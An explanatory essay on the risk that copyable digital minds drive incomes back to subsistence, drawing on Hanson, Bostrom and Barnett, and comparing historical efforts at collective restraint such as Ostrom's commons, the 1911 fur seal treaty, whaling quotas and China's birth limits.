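# Global coordination against hyper-Malthusian competition among future minds, and what past cases of collective restraint show

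## How copyable minds could return the world to subsistence living

Hyper-Malthusian competition is a possible future in which minds that run on computers multiply faster than any economy can grow, until most of them live at subsistence and spend nearly everything they have on staying in the competition. The term combines an old idea from economics, that population tends to grow until it has used up any gain in wealth, with the fact that anyone with spare hardware can copy software in moments. These digital minds could be AI systems or uploads, which are working software models of particular human brains and which some writers call emulations or ems. Since the 1990s, several writers have argued that unrestricted copying would end the prosperity of the past two centuries, and that only worldwide coordination could prevent this.

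### The trap and the escape

The economic idea goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), as the history blog ACOUP recounts in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025* (2025). Suppose a new crop doubles the harvest. Families eat better, more of their children live, and after some generations twice as many people work the same land. Each extra worker adds less than the one before, so income per head falls back until births only replace deaths. A society is in the Malthusian condition when its population has grown until average income is near subsistence. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, part of a graduate course in economic history, places most of humanity in this condition from about 5000 BC to 1500, when better technology increased the population without improving people's lives.

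Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the mechanism into a standard equation:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, and because a is less than 1, that amount shrinks as L grows. Extra capital doesn't fully make up for this. If workers and capital both double on the same land, the wage is multiplied by 2^(−c), which is a fall of about a fifth when c is 0.3. Only a rising A can keep wages from falling, and before the Industrial Revolution A rose too slowly.

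Humanity escaped subsistence living partly because innovation was fast and partly because people multiply slowly. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) gives two reasons for this slow growth. A couple can have at most about one child a year, and each child takes about fifteen years to mature. Couples in rich countries also want far fewer children than they could support. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved in a world without birth control and no longer maximise the number of descendants. People partly inherit their desire for large families, so birth rates in rich countries could eventually rise, but this takes many generations, and incomes have been rising for only about a dozen.

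### The lawyer who keeps copying

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if both brakes failed at once. He assumed that engineers would learn to scan and simulate a brain before they learned to write human-level intelligence from scratch. His argument doesn't depend much on that order, because Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect wages to fall in the same way for artificial minds in general.

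Hanson's central example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is indifferent to having the company. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with none of these. So she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living, and decides it would be if the copy's wages, plus any starting wealth, covered some minimum standard of living.

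The copy can start with a loan instead of a gift. If contract lawyers earn comfortably more than her minimum, a lender can advance the price of a new computer brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan out of her wages. She can start work at once because no one has to raise her or send her to law school.

As long as the wage stays above her minimum, she has the same reason to make another copy, and each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down. The process stops when pay reaches the lowest level that any capable upload in the trade will accept. This can happen even if most lawyers find the idea repellent, because it takes only a few willing ones, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high. At the end there are more contract lawyers than ever, many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of the profession consists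 of copies of one woman. The same thing happens later in trades where no upload has any training, because lenders can finance copies to learn a job when its wage exceeds an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning it.

A family of copies could try to act as a cartel, and Hanson expects some families to centralise decisions about how many copies to make. But such a cartel protects wages only until a different upload, willing to work for less, enters the trade.

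Hanson argues that copying would change values as well as wages. An upload would pass on her outlook to a copy far more faithfully than a parent does to a child, so the population would fill up with people who agree to be copied at low pay and who value life "even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people, since they make the best borrowers. Attitudes to death would shift too. A copy made for a gamble that will probably fail faces eviction from its hardware, and lineages that regard this as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening would take more of the profitable gambles. Hanson expects uploads to drop whatever doesn't earn back its cost through long-run productivity, but not to become as poor as possible, because lineages that copy recklessly go broke.

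Total wealth rises throughout, even as wages and wealth per mind fall. A human who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still grow richer.

### How quickly a surplus disappears

Suppose digital minds start with an income 1,000 times subsistence. Their number doubles every week, and the economy doubles every month, a few hundred times faster than it does today. After three months, or thirteen weeks, the population is 8,192 times its original size, while the economy is only eight times its original size. Income per head has therefore fallen by a factor of 1,024, to just below subsistence.

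In general, if R is the ratio of income to subsistence, p the doubling time of the population and g the doubling time of the economy, the surplus lasts for log₂R ÷ (1/p − 1/g). Because this duration grows only with the logarithm of R, starting from a million times subsistence instead of a thousand adds only three months.

The example simplifies by taking economic growth as given, although copies also work and so add to output. If only L grows in Barnett's equation, and labour's exponent a is 0.6, wages are inversely proportional to the population raised to the power 0.4. A thousandfold drop in wages then takes about 25 doublings of the population, or half a year instead of three months. Factories must also build the hardware. But when minds earn 1,000 times what they need, keeping them running takes a thousandth of output, and nearly all the rest can pay for more hardware and more minds.

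A better objection is that the new minds would also do research. Barnett thinks innovation could raise wages faster than copying lowers them, perhaps for many years. He doubts this could last forever, because productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Competition can push pay below the price of food if a machine can do the same work on less energy than a human body needs.

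Expanding into space would not prevent a return to subsistence. Bostrom observes that a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light gains resources only as a power of time, while free copying increases the population exponentially. The volume within reach grows as the cube of time, so after 1,000 years of expansion it would be growing by about 0.3 per cent a year. A population that doubled every two centuries would already be growing faster than that, and resources per head would be falling.

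A guaranteed income would not prevent this either. If each new mind can claim a share of a common fund, copying adds claims until the fund is exhausted, and Bostrom expects this to happen very quickly even with stellar economic growth. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book, mentions the alternative of requiring parents to endow their offspring with their own money. That would protect the common fund, but it would stop the lawyer only if the law also set the endowment high and forbade loans, which would amount to a limit on copying.

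### What competition would reward

Poverty is one half of the worry. The other half is what happens to the minds themselves, and here Bostrom offers two scenarios.

In the first scenario, "mindless outsourcers", uploads learn to separate mental functions into modules and trade them. An upload could rent a better arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, or have an executive module read its goals, make its personal decisions and manage its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to those that buy in modules. If no bundle of modules resembling a human mind turns out to be efficient, the process could end in a rich, complex civilisation with nobody conscious in it. In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the minds stay conscious, but competition removes humour, love, games and art, and leaves repetitive labour aimed at tiny gains in measured output.

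Bostrom takes little comfort from the possibility that play and art might survive as advertisements, as a peacock's tail advertises the bird's health. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, but uploads reproduce by copying. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly would also need less effort to certify its qualities than the mind would need to show them through a poem. And some costly displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, are not worth preserving.

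He argues that if unguided competition would lead to either scenario, only control over the competition can prevent it, but he does not claim that either is the default. He calls agents who remain conscious and do things for their own sake "eudaemonic", and he sees two ways to protect them.

One way to avoid a return to subsistence living is to prevent the emergence of minds that would sacrifice leisure to compete. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly faithful, so random mutation is manageable. But new kinds of minds would still emerge through learning, enhancement and the recombination of modules, and only a society that stopped changing could rule that out. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom concludes that prevention can play only a supporting role.

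The other option is to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing, subsidise minds of the eudaemonic type and ban the most dangerous designs, so that a life that includes some play remains viable. It need not eliminate everything else, since unconscious robots that add to total wealth might be very welcome.

A market alone would not preserve conscious and playful minds. Property rights might fail against immensely powerful rivals, and the values of the eudaemonic population might drift. Free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without practising it, is also a problem. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the far future, but each can see that one contribution changes almost nothing and spends the money elsewhere. The minds then disappear, although everyone would have paid to keep them.

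### Why local restraint fails

A country that adopted the taxes and subsidies alone would handicap its own most productive minds. Bostrom argues that selection would then resume among countries instead of among individuals. Countries that maximised output would outgrow those that protected leisure, and would eventually marginalise them or force them to give up the policy. Governments that saw this coming might abandon the policy before any rival overtook them.

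The spread of farming is a plausible precedent. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers around them. But farming fed more people per acre, and the larger populations tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. A band that kept foraging hurt its own prospects without stopping the spread of farming. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition shapes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

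In a simple version of this familiar dilemma, two powers, A and B, each decide whether to limit copying. The numbers below only rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's result first.

| | B limits copying | B copies freely |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits copying** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A copies freely** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B limits copying, A gets 3 by also limiting it and keeping its good life, or 4 by copying freely and trying for dominance. If B copies freely, A gets 1 if it limits copying and risks being overrun, or 2 if it copies freely and competes in poverty. Copying freely is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so they end up with 2 each, although both would prefer 3 each. This is a race to the bottom, in which each party gives up something it values to keep up and all end up worse off. They could escape through collective restraint, in which each forgoes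 the advantage on condition that the other does too, or because both are under a common rule. With two hundred powers instead of two, each is also tempted to leave the restraint to the other 199.

Assadi identifies conditions under which competition need not decide the matter, and each of them amounts to a change in the table.

A world government could punish free copying. A penalty of 2 would reduce A's payoffs for free copying from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 0, making it better for A to limit copying whatever B does. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses the broader term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that stays out of daily life, or even a moral code that everyone enforces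 on everyone else. But a singleton that goes bad is harder to escape or replace than a bad state, because it has no neighbours to take in its people or overtake it.

Multilateral coordination means restraint among independent powers with no authority above them. If each power can see what the others do and respond in kind, none can keep expanding while the others hold back, so the choice is between mutual restraint (3, 3) and mutual competition (2, 2). The response has to come quickly, because if copies double every week, a party that cheats undetected for ten weeks will have about a thousand times as many as it began with. The line between a tight alliance and a singleton is blurry, and Bostrom counts a stable enough alliance of leading powers as a singleton.

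Assadi's remaining condition is defensive advantage, a state of technology in which a group can ignore its competitors and still keep what it has. A then gets a payoff of 3 for limiting copying even if B copies without limit, and B gains nothing at A's expense. The Andaman islanders had something like this because farming peoples could not reach them before ships improved. But defensive advantage protects only what a group already holds, so everything unclaimed, including nearly all of space, would still go to whoever multiplied fastest.

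### Would it be so bad?

Hanson argues that uploads who copy themselves into poverty show that they prefer many poorer copies to one rich original, much as parents prefer children to the leisure they could otherwise have. In the reading group discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he argued that uploads on low wages would work long hours but without hunger, cold or sickness, in surroundings that people today would find luxurious. He also advises people to look at the lives of such descendants in detail before disowning them, since foragers despised farmers and farmers despised industrial life.

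For a digital mind, subsistence means earning just enough to rent the hardware it runs on. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could give such minds more pleasure than evolution ever allowed humans. A digital mind could therefore enjoy its life even if incomes fell a thousandfold.

Competition between copyable minds does nothing to protect their enjoyment of life. Pleasant surroundings last only while they don't reduce output. If a mind indifferent to them works slightly better, its copies take over. Consent is also a weak safeguard, because selection favours whoever consents most readily. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They would avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.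 Hanson's defence is strongest for early uploads, who are recognisably people. He concedes that projections become hard once minds can be merged, split or substantially redesigned, and the mindless outsourcers belong to that later stage.

In a talk given in December 2025 and posted the following month, Beren Millidge disputes the common fear that Malthusian competition strips away every value except reproduction. He points out that humans are a product of such competition. Affection and friendship made cooperation possible, and groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't. Anger led people to punish cheats, and play and curiosity helped them explore. He also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton have competed under Malthusian conditions for ages in a nearly uniform ocean without one species replacing the rest, because when a species becomes common, others gain an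 advantage by specialising against it.

According to Millidge, cooperative values depend on agents having roughly equal power, meeting repeatedly, remembering each other and gaining from trade. The agents must also be unable to calculate, case by case, when betrayal would pay, since he regards moral rules as a shortcut for creatures with that limit. Digital minds could fail to meet several of these conditions. Some might be vastly more powerful than others, some might merge, and some might be clever enough to make the calculation every time.

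His argument seriously weakens the idea that competition leaves nothing of value behind, but it weakens the prediction about income much less. Farmers in the agrarian age had love, duty and justice, but they were still poor and, by DeLong's account, shorter and sicker than their foraging ancestors. The argument also leaves open whether cooperation among digital minds would include anyone with nothing to trade.

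The outcome might not be terrible, but no one would control how it turned out, and it would be hard to reverse.

### What restraint would need

Any restraint would have to be worldwide. Hanson wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, a ban would only delay uploads until some country developed them. Bostrom has held the same position for two decades. Daniel S. Smith, reviewing *Deep Utopia* (2024) in a *Times of Israel* blog, reports that Bostrom still argues that population must come under transnational control.

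Global coordination would need to control copying itself, which can happen inside any sufficiently powerful computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore accept that society must be able to govern all hardware capable of running such minds, including private machines. They suggest a digital inspector that examines a machine, reports only whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memory of everything else. They also admit that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Hanson likewise thought covert copying might continue even under a world government.

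An agreement to limit copying would also have to be permanent. Most agreements can survive a lapse because the parties notice and repair the damage, but if one copy escaped and doubled every week, its descendants would match a population of a trillion in forty weeks. The institutions enforcing the agreement would also have to last in a society of digital minds, which could run much faster than human ones. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency in digital time, many could occur within one human lifetime. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left to support life.

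## Shared pastures, fishing grounds and whales

A race to the bottom among minds that can copy themselves would resemble the overgrazing of a village pasture. People have shared pastures, forests and fisheries for centuries, and their records are some of the best evidence on whether competitors can restrain themselves without a ruler forcing them to.

### One more cow

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) pictured a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it earns but bears only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, because all the herders share that damage.

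Suppose ten herders graze ten cows each, and each cow gives one unit of milk. Every cow beyond 100 lowers the yield of every cow by 0.01. A herder who adds an eleventh cow gets 11 × 0.99 = 10.89 units instead of 10. The other nine herders lose 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total, which is slightly more than she gains. But the others have the same incentive to add cows. If every herder keeps adding cows until another would not increase their own milk, they stop at about 18 each. Each cow then gives 0.2 units, so each herder gets 3.6 units from 18 cows, down from 10 units from ten cows.

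Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail because they favour people without a conscience. His remedies were to divide the pasture into private plots or, where no one can fence the resource, to adopt "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines. He also wanted coercion to limit human births.

*The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) points out that Hardin's logic depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules they live under and the resource itself. His herders make no rules, and anyone may join them.

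### Alanya and Törbel

Policy advisers who accepted Hardin's argument usually recommended state control or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described another arrangement, in which users make and enforce the rules themselves. She also showed that state control could make things worse. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had looked after for generations. Some of these governments hired too few foresters and paid them so badly that bribes became a normal part of their income. Anyone could then use forests that villagers had previously closed to outsiders.

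Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had about 100 fishers, many of them in boats of two or three people. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative developed a working system through more than ten years of trial and error. Every September the fishers list everyone with a license, including those outside the cooperative, and every usable fishing site by name. The sites are far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block the fish at the next. The fishers then draw lots for their starting sites. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May it moves one site west, so that everyone has an equal chance at the migrating fish.

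The system needs no paid inspectors. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will arrive early and find anyone who has sneaked in. The others will take his side, because they want the same protection when their own turn comes. Ostrom reports only a few violations, which the fishers dealt with at the local coffeehouse. Kaivanto (2018) shows mathematically that fishers will follow this kind of lottery without outside enforcement when the sites differ little in yield, because no one gains by leaving an assigned site while the others stay at theirs. If some sites are much better than others, the rightful holder has to be there to deter intruders. The rules don't limit how much anyone catches, so Alanya is better evidence about ending conflict than about preventing overfishing.

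Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, faced the problem Hardin described, the risk of overgrazing a shared pasture. Families own private plots for grain and hay but send their cows to a shared alpine meadow in summer. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send up more cows than he can feed through the winter. Winter feed is scarce and hard to increase, so a herder who wants to graze another cow must first find enough hay to keep it alive until spring. An official fines anyone who exceeds the limit and keeps half the fine. Cheating is hard to hide because the herdsmen count the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese.

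The shared meadow in Törbel has stayed productive for centuries. An outsider who bought land in the village gained a right to the meadow only if the existing members admitted him. Until the nineteenth century, the villagers also kept their numbers down through late marriage, celibacy, long gaps between births and emigration.

Villages in Japan controlled the number of claimants more directly. They granted rights in their forests and mountain meadows to a fixed list of households, and a household could not split in two without permission. A larger family therefore got no larger share. A guaranteed income that every new mind could claim would have no such limit, so copying could exhaust it.

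### Ostrom's principles and how they fared

Ostrom compared Törbel and the Japanese villages with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these institutions was over 100 years old and the oldest about 1,000. Their detailed rules differed, so she looked for shared features and proposed seven, plus an eighth for larger systems. She called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary.

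Ostrom was most surprised that the users in her cases monitored each other, since the watcher does the work and everyone shares the benefit. The fines they imposed were also usually a small fraction of what a cheat could gain. She argued that most people will keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it. Someone who checks on the neighbours learns whether they still are, which is useful to the checker as well as to the group. Small fines are enough to reassure people who already want to comply.

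They also leave room for good-faith disagreement. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people cutting poles on the closed commons, including the heads of leading households. They needed the poles to save their vegetable crops and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. As punishment, they had to donate to the village school.

Twenty years later, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies of the principles. It drew 77 cases, including failures, from the detailed studies and split three of the principles into two parts each. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each feature. The totals vary because many cases lacked information on some features.

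| Ostrom's principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
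| 4a. Monitors check on users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

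Every feature is associated with success, though the evidence for the eighth is weak. In the review, success correlates most strongly with having monitors who are users or answer to them. In Nepal, one group of villagers hired and supervised its own forest guards. In a nearby forest, where the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no say over them, overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

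The table can't show which way the causes run. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble. Conversely, a community that is falling apart may stop paying its monitors, and researchers would then record it as a failure that had no monitoring. Critics whose work Cox and colleagues reviewed also argue that the principles leave out deeper causes, such as trust and villagers' dependence on each other in many other ways. Several studies found that cooperation weakened as villages became more connected to outside markets and relied less on the shared resource.

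Ostrom's long-lived cases also have a selection problem, because she chose them for having lasted. A village that ruined its pasture in 1300 probably left no statutes to study, and a village that never made any rules had no institution to describe. The review includes failures, but only those that somebody wrote up. Of the 63 cases with information on who could use the resource, 33 succeeded and 30 failed, but that split depends on what researchers chose to study and is no guide to how often shared resources survive. Ostrom's cases are enough to refute Hardin's claim that a commons must end in ruin, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a new group is to succeed.

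### Paying four countries to stop hunting seals at sea

Hardly any of these communities were sovereign. Turkish law recognised Alanya's cooperative, and each year the fishers left a signed copy of their list with the mayor and the gendarmes. States have no such authority above them, but four states solved a commons problem in the North Pacific in 1911.

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands and spend much of the year at sea. After buying Alaska in 1867, the United States leased the hunting rights on the Pribilof Islands to one company and declared the eastern Bering Sea closed to foreign sealers. According to *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the US ocean agency NOAA, these controls led other nations to hunt the seals in open water. One country's restraint had made the killing more wasteful by moving it out to sea. Hunters on land could pick out young males that the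 herd could spare, but at sea they often shot females, whose deaths could also kill an unborn pup and leave another to starve on the beach. Many wounded animals escaped or sank. NOAA puts the Pribilof herd at a low of 216,000 in 1912.

In *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain, acting for Canada, banned sealing at sea across the North Pacific, except by indigenous people who hunted from small canoes without firearms. A ban alone would have left the trade to the countries with breeding islands. Canada had none and Japan's herd was much smaller than the American one, so the treaty compensated them with a share of the skins. The United States and Russia each had to give 15 per cent of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15 per cent to Japan. Japan had to give 10 per cent of its skins to each of the other three. If the Americans took 60,000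 skins in a year, Canada and Japan would each receive 9,000 without sending out a ship.

Because there might be few skins to share while the herd recovered, the United States advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each against future deliveries. It also promised each at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in any year when it stopped the commercial hunt. If the herd fell below 100,000 seals, the United States could suspend both skins and payments, so the countries that gave up hunting at sea had their own reason to want the herd to grow.

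Any party could seize a ship it caught sealing, although only the ship's own country could try the offenders. The parties closed their ports to sealers and their markets to skins without an official mark from the country that owned the breeding ground. A fifth country could still have sent out ships, but it would have struggled to sell the skins. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, lists this barrier to newcomers among five reasons the treaty succeeded. The others are the ban itself, the sharing of the catch, measures that kept countries in the agreement, and measures that made them comply.

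The herd recovered. Observers quoted by What Is Missing, a website about vanishing species, estimated it at about 1.5 million some forty years after it nearly went extinct. The treaty lasted until 1941, a year after Japan gave notice of withdrawal. A successor ran from 1957 to 1984 and carried a harsher threat. If the parties could not agree on how to deal with a violation, any one of them could end the whole agreement in nine months, which would allow hunting at sea to resume. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, regards this as a strong incentive to comply, since all four countries would lose.

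### Whaling quotas and the moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, which governments created under a convention of 1946, tried to limit the Antarctic whale catch with a single quota measured in "blue whale units". One blue whale equaled two fin whales or six sei whales, so crews had no reason to spare the rarest species. At first no country had its own share, and each fleet raced to kill as many whales as it could before the quota was reached. A government could exempt itself from a decision by filing an objection, which made the commission reluctant to cut the quota even as whales became scarce.

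For decades, each country also supplied the inspectors on its own factory ships. This let the Soviet Union hide the killing of about 180,000 whales between the late 1940s and the 1970s. It killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the southern hemisphere but reported fewer than 3,000. Other countries learned the scale of the deception only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists released the true records. The commission had been using badly wrong figures to set quotas, and the Soviet Union had benefited from the restraint of whalers from honest countries.

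In 1982 the commission voted to reduce all commercial quotas to zero, starting in 1986. By then most of its members had no whaling industry to lose, and several of the large species were too scarce to be worth hunting. The United States pressed reluctant countries by threatening to restrict their access to its fishing grounds. Norway objected to the moratorium, and both Norway and Iceland later resumed commercial whaling. Japan left the commission in 2019.

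The moratorium on commercial whaling still stands. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Antigua and Barbuda, backed by Palau and others, proposed a resolution to make commercial whaling possible again at the commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia. The resolution was dropped on the last day. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, under discussion since the 1990s, also missed the majority it needed again (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, 2026). Such changes require three-quarters of the votes, which protects the moratorium but also blocks stronger measures.

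Three countries still hunt whales commercially, according to *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)* (Kämmerer, 2026), a background article for the campaign group Pro Wildlife. *IWC70 Hobart 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026) puts the number of whales killed since 1986 at over 45,000, or about 1,100 a year. In some years of the early 1960s, whalers killed more than 60,000. Much of the fall in catches came before the moratorium, as fleets ran out of whales. But some species have had time to recover, and *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (The Queenslander, 2026) mentions about 50,000 humpbacks on their yearly journey to Antarctic feeding grounds.

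### From villages to states

Agreements between states can have clear membership, as those within villages do, but it takes work. The sealing treaty had four parties and a trade ban to discourage other countries from hunting seals. The whaling commission was open to any government, including those that had never hunted whales. This made the moratorium possible, but it also meant that some governments made rules they didn't have to live under. The countries that still wanted to hunt felt that others had imposed the ban on them, and they could opt out.

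The number of countries also affects how much an agreement can achieve. FAO's study concludes that a few countries can sustain an agreement with large benefits, because each has much to lose if the others retaliate. Among many countries, each has more reason to rely on the others' restraint, and in the study's model cooperation lasts only when it adds little to what countries would have done anyway. The study quotes a scholar who concluded in 1984 that, apart from the fur seal convention, the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970 had arguably made no significant difference to the state of fisheries and wildlife.

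Mutual monitoring is harder to carry over to international agreements. In Alanya and Törbel, people monitored one another in the course of their ordinary work. The sealing treaty made monitoring nearly as easy by moving the hunt onto a few islands, where officials could count both the seals and the skins. Patrols then only had to look for ships hunting at sea, which the treaty banned. Foreign rivals could see almost nothing of what happened aboard an Antarctic factory ship. A limit on copying minds would be hard to monitor for the same reason, since no one can tell from the outside how many minds a computer is running.

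Cox and colleagues did not test Ostrom's principles on large systems and remain unsure how far they apply there. They think the features most likely to apply include fair shares of costs and benefits, ways of settling disputes, and a voice in making the rules. The sealing treaty had at least fair shares, but countries did not agree on shares of the whaling quotas until the 1960s, when the damage was well advanced.

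States deal with each other repeatedly and outlast any villager, but they can leave an agreement more easily. A Törbel family that quit the village association would have lost its summer pasture and still had to face its neighbours every day. Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the day after it left the International Whaling Commission.

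## Limits on human births

Hardin compared having a large family in a welfare state to adding a cow to a shared pasture, because parents decide how many children to have while everyone shares the cost of raising them. Limits on births are the closest historical parallel to a limit on copying minds, because both restrict reproduction itself.

### Conscience and coercion

Hardin's objection to appeals to conscience is clearest with births. If children take after their parents, through genes or upbringing, couples who ignore a plea for smaller families leave more descendants who will ignore it too. Suppose nine couples in ten have two children, the tenth has three, and everyone follows their parents' example. After six generations, most people are descended from the couples who had three.

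Hardin's model for mutually agreed coercion was the ban on bank robbery. Everyone gives up the freedom to rob, and nobody tries to stop robbers by appealing to their sense of responsibility. He rejected a 1967 statement by some thirty governments that only the family could decide its own size, but he did not say what the penalty for an extra child should be. Within a decade, China and India were both coercing parents on a huge scale without having asked for their agreement.

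### China's rules

China's compulsory limits on births began about ten years before the one-child policy, as Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) show in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*. In the early 1970s the government launched the "later, longer, fewer" campaign. Women had to wait until 25 to marry in the cities and 23 in the countryside. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and could have no more than two children in the cities or three in the countryside.

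Birth-planning workers in every village and urban workplace kept records of each woman's contraception and menstrual cycle to catch unauthorised pregnancies early. They pressed women to have abortions and threatened to deny extra babies the household registration that gave access to rations and schooling. During the 1970s the total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates) fell from almost six to 2.7 or 2.8.

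China's leaders wanted the birth rate lower still so that income per head would grow faster. Song Jian, a missile scientist, gave them projections showing that the population could pass four billion by 2080, and his group put the ideal at 700 million or less. In 1980 the government told most couples to stop at one child.

The rule had many exceptions. Ethnic minorities had looser limits, and couples could have two children if both spouses were only children. The government tried to enforce a one-child limit in the countryside, but in 1984 it let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Two populous provinces, Jiangsu and Sichuan, still limited almost everyone to one child. Whyte and colleagues report that if everyone had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s, close to two-thirds of the population would have had only one child.

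China's enforcement was most violent in 1983, when doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and fitted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Even so, fertility fluctuated through most of the 1980s and fell further only after the government made senior local officials answerable for births. Officials who missed the target could lose a promotion or even their job, however well the local economy was doing. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) reports that parents who broke the rules typically owed two to seven years' income.

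Officials enforced the limits with coerced abortions as well as fines. The American researcher Steven Mosher, who lived in a village in Guangdong in 1979 and 1980, reported that officials held dozens of pregnant women for days or weeks and harangued them to consent to abortions, some in the last three months of pregnancy. In 2012, officials forced a woman named Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy, and photographs of her beside the stillborn child spread online. Many parents who were allowed only one or two children also aborted girls to have a son.

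China announced the end of its one-child policy in October 2015 and allowed couples to have two children from the following January. Births rose by 1.3 million in 2016, as Whyte notes in *Ending China's One-Child Policy*, but the increase did not last. The government raised the limit to three in 2021. Women in China now have fewer than 1.4 children on average.

### Did the policy prevent 400 million births?

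Chinese officials have long said that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The figure grew out of a study that the birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Researchers fitted a straight line to China's birth rate from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and calculated that there had been 338 million fewer births than the line implied. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the effects of the campaign before it.

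Whyte and colleagues call the claim "entirely bogus". The straight line implied that China would still have had 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. They compared this with 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits. The average birth rate in those countries had fallen from 35.6 to 22.0 by 1998. China's economy also grew much faster than most of theirs, which should have made its birth rate fall faster. At least 70 per cent of the fall in China's fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began.

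Goodkind used the same comparison with 16 countries to argue against the paper that made it. He projected China's population forward from 1970 as if its fertility had followed theirs, and found that by 2015 it would have been 520 million larger. When he used Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy, as the model, the difference was 360 million. These figures count missing people, including the children that women who were never born would have had, so they continue to grow after the rules end.

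He attributed about 120 million of the 520 million to the campaign of the 1970s and 400 million to the one-child era. This split depends on his assumption that, without the one-child policy, fertility would have risen back towards the level of the other countries. He expected a rebound because the government let people marry younger in 1980, and the break-up of collective farms weakened the system that monitored births and gave farmers a reason to want more sons. If the policy kept fertility from rising under these pressures, it had an effect even if fertility did not fall.

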